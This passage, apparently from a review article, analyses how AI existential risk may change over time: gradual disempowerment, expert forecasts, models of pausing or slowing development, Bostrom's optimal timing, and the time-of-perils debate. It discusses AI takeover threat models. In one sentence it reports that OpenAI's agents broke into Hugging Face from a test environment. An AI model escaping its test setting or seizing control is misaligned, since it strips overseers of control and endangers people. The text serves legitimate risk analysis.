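The reply also raises the possibility that an AI stays aligned until an unusual situation sends it into a runaway loop. This is compatible with a one-time gamble whose result takes a long time to appear. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of having such a flaw, and a flawed AI has a 1 percent chance each year of meeting the trigger. The chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent in the first decade and 6 percent in the first century, but it never exceeds 10 percent. The danger would last for centuries,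 even though the system's design fixed the total risk at the start.

The reply also suggests that even a well-designed AI might always have a tiny chance of choosing a harmful strategy, in which case the risk would have no such limit. But a single random slip would rarely be enough to cause a catastrophe. Taking over the world would probably require many harmful decisions in a row, and after one the AI would usually return to its normal goals and could undo the damage. This kind of risk is serious mainly if one action can do irreversible harm, or if a slip changes the AI's later behavior.

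The argument that the danger ends after a transition is stronger if one AI system, or a few cooperating ones, can reliably check their own upgrades, while the argument that it persists is stronger if many developers keep building new systems under competitive pressure. Neither argument covers a world in which every AI system does what its owner wants and people still lose control.

### Losing influence without a takeover

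In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI plotting to seize power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the US, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output.

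AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI systems can outcompete one that does not. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics too. Kulveit and colleagues think humans might stay rich for a while as their share of power shrinks, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. They consider human extinction plausible.

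This seriously challenges the single-peak view because aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not prevent it. A perfectly obedient AI that helps one company beat its rivals still adds to the pressure on them to replace people. A superintelligence that protected humanity as a whole might stop the process, but one that served only its owner might speed it up.

Gradual disempowerment also differs from a repeated gamble because its damage accumulates. A player who survives a round of Russian roulette is no worse off than before, but each year of gradual disempowerment leaves people with less power to change course. Suppose labor's share of output starts at 60 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, and that people lose control for good once it drops below 20 percent. They would reach that point in the 22nd year, although the share never fell by more than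 three percentage points in a year. The yearly hazard would be zero for 21 years and then 100 percent, so a record of safe years would not show that the next year was safe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how societies resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but Jedlička also expects feedback that counters it, for example when people organize against a technology that threatens them. The path could then branch or reverse. Jedlička makes the same criticism of a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI build up until society collapses.

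Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who do not. Jedlička's objection is still a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, because governments can restrict a technology even when it is profitable. However, resistance would not necessarily make the world safer. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause major social conflict before anyone builds it. That would add an earlier peak to the hazard curve.

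### Why "by 2100" does not give a yearly risk

Most forecasts give a probability for only one date, so they don't show which curve people expect. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People who worry about these risks are more likely to attend such a meeting, so AI experts in general would probably give lower answers.

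It is tempting to spread the 25 percent evenly over the 74 years, which gives 0.39 percent a year. But that assumes a constant hazard, and very different curves produce the same total by 2100:

| Hazard curve | Risk in the first ten years | By 2100 | By 2200 | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak, all in the first ten years | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Constant | 3.8 percent | 25 percent | 49 percent | 98 percent |
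| Rising steadily from zero | 0.5 percent | 25 percent | 80 percent | practically certain |
| Equal peaks in years 20, 45, 70 and so on | zero | 25 percent | 49 percent | 98 percent |

People who believe the hazard peaks early and people who believe it rises steadily would give the same answer to the survey. But the first group should be very worried about the next ten years and not at all about the next century, while the second should think the opposite.

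The median survey respondent also gave a 50 percent chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected this sooner tended to give a higher risk by 2100, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

This is at most weak evidence against state risk. An earlier arrival leaves more years of exposure before 2100, but that raises the total risk only slightly. If the hazard begins when such AI arrives and then stays constant, a 25 percent risk by 2100 for arrival in 2033 falls only to 21 percent for arrival in 2045. That difference would be hard to detect because respondents disagreed so much about the risk for other reasons.

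### Forecasts for the next thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is more informative because it asked about several periods. The study brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, who spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, debating and making forecasts. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events.

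The two groups still disagreed about the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, with a median estimate of 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

The gap was much smaller for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These also included AI causing the human population to fall by half, or average well-being to fall below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group put the total chance at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent. The median forecasts for each period imply very different hazard curves:

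| Period | Concerned group | Implied yearly hazard | Skeptics | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35 percent | 0.56 percent | 7.6 percent | 0.10 percent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 percent | 0.05 percent | 12 percent | 0.14 percent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 percent | 0.002 percent | 20 percent | 0.03 percent |

The yearly hazards are calculated on the condition that nothing bad has happened earlier. For example, the concerned group's forecast is 3 percent for the 22nd century, with a 65 percent chance that nothing bad has happened by then. Dividing 3 by 65 gives a risk of 4.6 percent for that century, or about 0.05 percent a year.

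The concerned group's hazard falls by a factor of 12 after 2100 and by a further factor of more than 20 after 2200, which is close to the single-peak view. The skeptics' hazard rises slightly and then falls to about a third of its starting level. The skeptics are therefore more pessimistic than the concerned group about every period after 2100, and from 2200 onwards their implied hazard is almost 18 times as high.

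These hazards are approximate. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40 percent, while their median for the total is 30 percent, because medians of separate questions need not sum to the median of the total. Scaling the skeptics' medians down by a quarter would not change which group is more pessimistic after 2100. Some of the outcomes are also reversible (a population can recover after falling by half), so the curve for irreversible catastrophe could look different.

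The skeptics' curve may be flatter because they expect a single peak of danger but do not know when it will come, rather than because they expect lasting danger. Suppose a forecaster believes that one dangerous year will carry a 30 percent risk, and that it is equally likely to be any of the next thousand years. The forecaster's estimate for any given year is then 0.03 percent, which looks like a constant low risk even though the forecaster believes 999 of those years are safe.

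Other answers in the study fit this explanation. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the long delay that skeptics expect as a question for further research.

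If the skeptics think the danger will come mainly with this displacement, the two groups could agree on the shape of the risk curve and disagree mostly about when it peaks and how high. The forecasts are from 2023, so a skeptic who has since come to expect displacement much sooner should also expect the danger sooner. A skeptic who expects a constant hazard from powerful AI has less reason to make that change.

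Forecasters could separate the two views by estimating the chance of a catastrophe during AI's second twenty years as the main force shaping the world, given that the first twenty passed without one. Someone who expects a single peak in danger would give a much lower estimate than for the first twenty years, while someone who expects the danger to persist would give a similar or higher one, regardless of when they expect AI to take on that role.

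## Does slower development lower the total risk?

Slower AI development gives people more time to make the next model safe, but it also prolongs their exposure to the risks of existing models. Researchers who have modelled this trade-off disagree about which effect is larger, and some conclude that speeding up would be safer. Their answers depend mostly on whether the danger accumulates over time or comes from each new advance, and on how much people learn while they wait.

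### If the danger grows with time

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard at any moment depends only on how advanced technology is. The world passes through each level of technology once, so the cumulative hazard is the sum, over all levels, of

hazard rate at that level × time spent there.

If a level carries a hazard of 2 percent a year and the world spends five years at it, that level adds 0.10 to the total hazard. If the world moves through it twice as fast, it adds 0.05. Faster progress shrinks every level's contribution, so it lowers the total risk whenever the sum of those contributions is finite. If the sum is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration does not change that.

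Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays at its present level forever. Going backwards would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to repeat the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and after enough such setbacks one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

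The gain from speed can be small. In one of their simulations, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. If safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier example, faster technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI seems closer to this case, since capability research is speeding up but laws and institutions still take years to change.

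Even where the speed of development doesn't affect whether a catastrophe happens, it can affect when. A society that stopped development when the hazard was one in 100,000 a year would last 100,000 years on average. If it continued until the hazard settled at 1 percent a year, it would last about a century after that point. Catastrophe is certain eventually in both cases, but few people would consider them equally good.

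### If each advance carries its own risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a 2016 model in which the economist Charles Jones instead assumes that developing a new technology is like a round of Russian roulette, with a fixed chance of catastrophe however many other experiments are under way. Ten experiments then carry the same total risk whether they take ten years or one, and the only way to lower it is to stop before running all ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same assumption in Jones's 2024 model of AI risk.

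They generalize this by letting the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ−1):

| Exponent ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Cumulative hazard at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only time matters) | unchanged | half as large |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as large |
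| 1 (Jones) | twice as high | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 1.4 times as large |
| 2 | four times as high | twice as large |

An exponent above 1 means that simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, for example because the same few people have to check all of them. The risk also depends on how many experiments each safeguard can cover. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at many biology laboratories at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Similarly, one AI monitoring program can cover many models, but each new model needs its own investigation. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI, though a value above 1 seems plausible when developers release models faster than they can study them.

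Most real technologies carry both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, uses this to argue against slowing down, saying that waiting does not eliminate risk and that risk is instead "outrun".

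The safest speed of development can be above zero but still well below the present one. Suppose that living with existing technology adds one percentage point of hazard a year, that progress at the present speed adds another four, and that the annual hazard from progress rises with the square of its speed. A year's worth of progress at the present speed then adds five points. At half speed, the same progress takes two years and adds four points, two from existing technology and two from the progress itself. At a quarter of the speed, it adds five again. Half speed is the safest in this example, although stopping altogether would eventually make catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

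### Gan's model

None of these calculations gives people a way to use the extra time. Gan's model does, by adding a stock of safety knowledge that grows month by month. Capability, F, rises from 0, where AI fully automates coding, to 1, where it dominates top human experts. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S).

- **h(F)** is the state risk of running a model of capability F for a month.
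- **k(F)F′** is the step risk. Each unit of capability gained carries a risk k(F), and F′ is the number of units gained per month.
- **e^(−S)** is the protection from safety knowledge, S. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk for the current model and every later one.

Slower development here adds months of state risk at each level of capability, but it also lowers step risk by letting knowledge build up before the next level arrives. Without the knowledge term, the step risk across all levels would be the same at any speed, as in Jones's model, and slowing down could only raise the total risk.

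The calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent risk over 18 months of full-speed development, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that AI makes research ten times as fast by the end. Under these assumptions, the first half of the capability growth takes 15 months and the second half takes only three.

Gan also places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the second half of the climb, the last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, when catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent likely. This steep rise is a modelling choice, and much of what the model implies about pauses follows from it. Waiting at the beginning adds little risk because the early models are fairly safe, and the knowledge gained then protects against nearly all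 the danger still to come.

### A twelve-month pause, step by step

Suppose that developers stop improving their models for the first twelve months, keep up their usual safety research, and then carry on as before.

1. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months multiply it by 0.356.
2. The cumulative hazard of the development that follows falls from 1.386 to 1.386 × 0.356, or 0.493.
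3. The pause has a cost, because people keep running the first model. Its hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, which adds 0.018.
4. The new total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent.

Gan chose the figure of 8.3 percent so that the answer would come out at 40. The AI Futures Project had guessed that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represents that system as a pause at the start, during which computing power doesn't grow. The figures of 75 and 40 percent are therefore both judgments, and treating the second as the effect of a pause is a further assumption, so they aren't evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk by that much. Gan says that the numbers "are not estimates".

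### If safety research achieves less

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent:

| Later hazard removed per month | Total risk with a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|
| 15.8 percent (twice Gan's rate of learning) | 17 percent |
| 8.3 percent (Gan's figure) | 40 percent |
| 4.2 percent | 57 percent |
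| 2.1 percent | 67 percent |
| none | 76 percent |

If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the pause reduces the risk by only about half as much. If the research achieves nothing, the pause slightly increases the risk, because people spend another year exposed to the first model.

Safety knowledge can also become less useful as models change. Gan considers a twelve-month pause in which developers move their capability research budget into safety. The pause would cut the total risk from 75 to 15 percent if everything they learn still applies to later models, but only to about 31 percent if half of what they learn at the start is useless by the end.

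Spreading a slowdown over the whole period can do more harm than an early pause. One rule in Gan's paper limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power instead of 50 percent, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a rule that makes companies do their research with models 21 months out of date raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

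Capping the hazard itself also depends on productive safety research. Gan studies a cap of about 1.6 percent per company per month, close to the AI Futures Project's 1 percent. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as hazardous as the cap allows. Even if developers devoted all their computing power to safety, they would need at least 17 months to learn enough. If they can delay by at most a year before a foreign rival catches up, no policy can keep to the cap if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. In the simulations, the cap causes a delay of 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

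However, Gan also finds that if computing power keeps growing during an early one-year pause, the pause lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent even if nobody learns anything. Developers have more computing power when they resume, so they pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes an exponent of 1 for step risk. With a higher exponent, the sudden catch-up could raise the risk, which is the usual objection to letting unused computing power accumulate.

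### When a pause pays

Gan derives a simple test for a short pause, on the assumption that development afterwards continues as it would have done. The pause lowers the total risk if

share of later hazard removed per month × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of standing still.

At the start, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. After about 16 months the inequality reverses. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

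The case for pausing early is weaker if stronger models make better subjects for safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the earliest knowledge fades, the best time for a year's pause is just after the ninth month, which would leave a risk of 27 percent. Pausing at the start would leave a risk of 30 percent, which is only slightly higher.

The test also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level. Someone who expects a single peak of danger should want to slow down well before it. But if the danger persists, knowledge gained late still protects everyone afterwards, so there is also a much stronger case for slowing down near the end.

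### One company or everyone

A slowdown by one developer achieves less than the same slowdown by all. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, three competing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a single rule that binds all three and serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1 percent. Each company races because it gains the whole commercial advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger. When one slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way.

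*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes development faster and more dangerous. If the number of companies exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though each expects that success would leave it worse off.

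Countries face the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader. Some rules that lower the risk from the leader's own AI then raise the risk for the world, because they delay the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. An agreement to pause together avoids this, but it becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows. The rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years.

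A company can get some of the benefit of a slowdown without slowing development. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent and no new capability is delayed, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. This result uses the same fitted productivity as the pause result, so it is no better supported.

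### Bostrom's case for short delays

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens the launch to surgery that might kill a patient with severe heart disease, who will certainly die without it.

His basic calculation counts only the years of life of people alive today. They have 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them a longer life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. A risk this high can look acceptable because the calculation leaves out future generations.

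Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for two starting levels of risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting at 20 percent | Starting at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| none | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1 percent | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
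| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99 percent | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

The best delays are short at both ends of the table, where the risk falls very slowly or very quickly. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any one year. Launching now at a risk of 50 percent gives that person a 50 percent chance of a very long life. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers this chance to 0.975 × 0.505, or 49.2 percent, so it is better to launch now. If the risk falls by 99 percent a year, the chance after one year is 97 percent, and waiting a second year would lower it because almost no AI risk is left to remove. Long delays make sense only between these extremes. Even then, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model can come while the risk is still substantial. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that time is when the chance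 of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent.

The results are sensitive to what people value. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people care 3 percent less about each later year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is again best.

Bostrom prefers to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, and assumes that the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the year after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

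Gan's model implies that waiting so late is dangerous, because it assumes that a powerful system poses a risk every month that it exists. Bostrom's model assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system that nobody has deployed is harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, which suggests that a developer can't count on a system being harmless before its release.

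Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work towards less careful developers or the military, or end in a sudden burst of progress because hardware and algorithms kept improving during it. These are serious practical objections, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

### Replies to Bostrom

Most of the criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about whose interests count. One commenter objects that the calculation leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another argues that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, each would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

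Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. He notes that several of his earlier papers gave future generations full weight. Another commenter defends the focus on living people, pointing to falling birth rates and to a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But the calculation assumes indifference to whether future people exist at all, which goes further than caring less about them. Even modest concern for later generations would lengthen the optimal delays.

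If the goal is to minimize the risk of extinction, the best delay can be much longer. The yearly risk of waiting is then the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause, which replaces the 2.5 percent chance that a person dies. Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year and that a successful superintelligence would remove it. If the AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to just under 1 percent.

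## Is there reason to expect the risk to fall close to zero?

Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, however fast AI develops. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Most of the debate about this hypothesis concerns all threats to humanity, with AI among the largest.

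David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, traces the name "time of perils" to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations limit their use of that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Toby Ord combined these ideas in *The Precipice*, where he estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and hopes that humanity will grow wise enough to handle its power.

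### Thorstad's challenge

Many people who worry about extinction believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because the future could be very long. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. His Simple Model, taken from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

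Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which together make v/r.
3. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r, or f × v.

Reducing the risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 percent risk is ten times as likely to save the future as halving a 2 percent risk, but the future it saves is on average only a tenth as long. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, which is a great deal for the people alive today but not astronomical.

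Under different assumptions, high risk often lowers the value of risk reduction even more. If a century's value is proportional to its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and 50 times the present century when it is 0.2 percent. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56 centuries if the risk starts at 20 percent.

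The result changes if the high risk is confined to a "time of perils". The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth, measured in centuries like the present one, if the risk is 20 percent per century during the perilous period and then drops.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
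| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Reducing the risk now has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

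Thorstad finds little reason to expect the risk to fall close to zero. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad also doubts that growing wisdom will be enough. A country with 5 percent of the world's people might neglect the other 95 percent. Uniting all countries under one government would make humanity's survival at most twenty times as important to that government, whereas a fall in risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent is 2,000-fold.

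*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, called the hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* concludes only that the hypothesis is not well supported, which is easier to defend. It also sets aside one of the main reasons for thinking that AI risk peaks only once, which is that advanced AI could itself end the danger.

### Three replies

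Critics object that it is implausible for the risk to stay constant forever. Dismissing the possibility of a very long future would require being almost certain that humanity will never reach a safe condition. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk drops from 20 to 0.01 percent per century after two centuries, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, or 160 times as much as in the Simple Model.

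This is a good reply, but it works only if the same possible world is dangerous now and safe later. Suppose instead that the risk is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be 40 percent or 0.01 percent per century. The average risk this century is then 20 percent, and the chance of a very long future is even. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century, because that is its value in both worlds under the Simple Model. Uncertainty about a constant risk makes long survival more likely, as in the earlier example of easy and hard alignment, but it doesn't make reducing the risk astronomically valuable.

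Another reply is that engineers have often reduced failure rates enormously, for example in aircraft and computers. A 2,000-fold reduction seems less extraordinary as a steady trend, since a risk that falls by 10 percent a year falls that far in about 72 years. But aircraft engineers could learn from crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

Critics also argue that the rival hypotheses need just as much defence. Humanity has existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk cannot have been 20 percent per century for most of that time. If it is that high now, it must have risen recently. It could stay high or fall again, and neither should count as the default. The earlier upper estimate for natural extinction risk, one in 870,000 a year, is about 0.011 percent per century. Returning to the level of risk before modern technology would therefore bring the risk almost down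 to the level in the bottom row of the table.

However, the time of perils hypothesis requires the risk to fall soon and close to zero, which is only one of many ways the risk could change. If large changes in risk are rare, the present level is more likely to last. These replies show that the hypothesis is a reasonable possibility but not that it is likely, which would require something to push the risk down.

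### How growing richer could lower the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose that growing wealth could bring the risk close to zero, because safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer. They call the result an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a pattern some economists see in pollution, which rises as a country industrializes and falls once people can afford to clean it up.

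Their model works as follows.

1. Technology determines the most that people could consume, A, which grows at a constant rate g.
2. A planner chooses the share x that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by doing without dangerous products.
3. The hazard rate is a constant times A^α × x^β. Better technology raises the danger, and giving up consumption lowers it.
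4. At first people are poor, so extra consumption is very valuable and the future they could lose is worth relatively little. The planner lets them consume everything, and the hazard rises.
5. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them, while a catastrophe would destroy a better future.
6. Eventually it becomes worth giving up some consumption for safety. The planner gives up a growing share from then on, and the hazard falls.

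The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations, because the hazard follows the same rise and fall at any ordinary discount rate.

In the simulation with a 65 percent chance of survival, potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks at just under 0.2 percent a year about 25 years from now, and in the long run falls by 0.4 percent a year. More than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak because the decline is slow. The hazard takes about 1,800 years from the peak to fall to 0.01 percent per century. The simulation therefore supports a good chance of long-term survival, but not the short time of perils that Thorstad's opponents need.

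A century after the peak, people also give up roughly 70 percent of their potential consumption for safety. They still become richer, because potential consumption grows fast enough to outweigh the shrinking share they keep.

### When survival is possible

Two conditions on the parameters determine whether humanity has a chance of surviving forever in this model.

The first condition is that β must be greater than α, so that when technology improves, holding consumption fixed and putting all the gains into safety lowers the hazard. With the simulation's values, α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology, A, at fixed consumption halves the hazard. If β is no greater than α, this strategy can't lower the hazard, and people can escape catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

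The other condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1, meaning that an extra dollar loses more than half its value when consumption doubles. The table uses the simulation's other parameters.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
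|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 percent of its old value | settles at 0.5 percent a year | zero |
| 1 | 50 percent | falls in proportion to 1/t | zero |
| 1.5 | 35 percent | falls by 0.4 percent a year | about 65 percent |
| 2 | 25 percent | falls by 0.67 percent a year | above zero |

The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the expected loss from the extra danger, which depends on the hazard and the value of the future. If γ is above 1, this benefit shrinks towards zero as people grow richer while the value of the future levels off, so the planner tolerates less and less danger. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the planner accepts a constant hazard forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls like the terms of the harmonic series, which is too slow to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

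Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from economic research, so the condition on γ looks plausible. They have less evidence for the condition on β and α, which they justify partly by pointing out that survival would otherwise be impossible. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people can always make themselves safer by giving up consumption.

For the risk to approach zero, growth must also continue forever. Thorstad calculates in another context that if income per person grew by 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, which is hard to take seriously. If growth instead stopped 1,000 years after the peak, when potential consumption had risen about 500 million-fold, the hazard would stay at roughly 0.0025 percent a year, and humanity would last another 40,000 years on average.

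Thorstad's criticisms are of an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk. He objects that the main dangers, such as misaligned AI, come from technology instead. This objection doesn't apply to the newer model, in which technology itself raises the hazard. The risk also rises and then falls if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it, though β must then be larger.

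Another of Thorstad's objections, that safety research can create new dangers, still applies. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. AI safety research has a similar problem if developers rely on powerful AI systems to do it.

### Does the mechanism work for AI?

The model has a single planner who sets safety policy for the whole world, whereas AI companies and countries compete, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. If whoever sets safety policy gives the loss of humanity's future only a tenth of the weight that the planner does, a simulation with the same equations has the hazard rising for about 80 years longer and peaking at about 0.9 percent a year. The hazard still falls afterwards, but the chance of surviving forever drops from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent. If competition prevents anyone from holding back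 at all, the hazard never stops rising.

Getting richer may not weaken the motive to compete. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the earlier model, a commenter argues that fear of conquest or of falling behind can drive spending on dangerous technology however much people consume. A rich country might care less than a poor one about another 1 percent of consumption but just as much about losing a war.

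Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, is somewhat more hopeful. In this draft paper's growth model, competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, provided that racing raises their consumption. The wealth effect can therefore work without a planner, although competitors could often do better by cooperating. More trust between them improves the outcome, and so does a large lead, because the leader can then be careful and still win. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider that the risk could rise and then fall, but warn that poor coordination could prevent the fall and that people may notice the danger too late.

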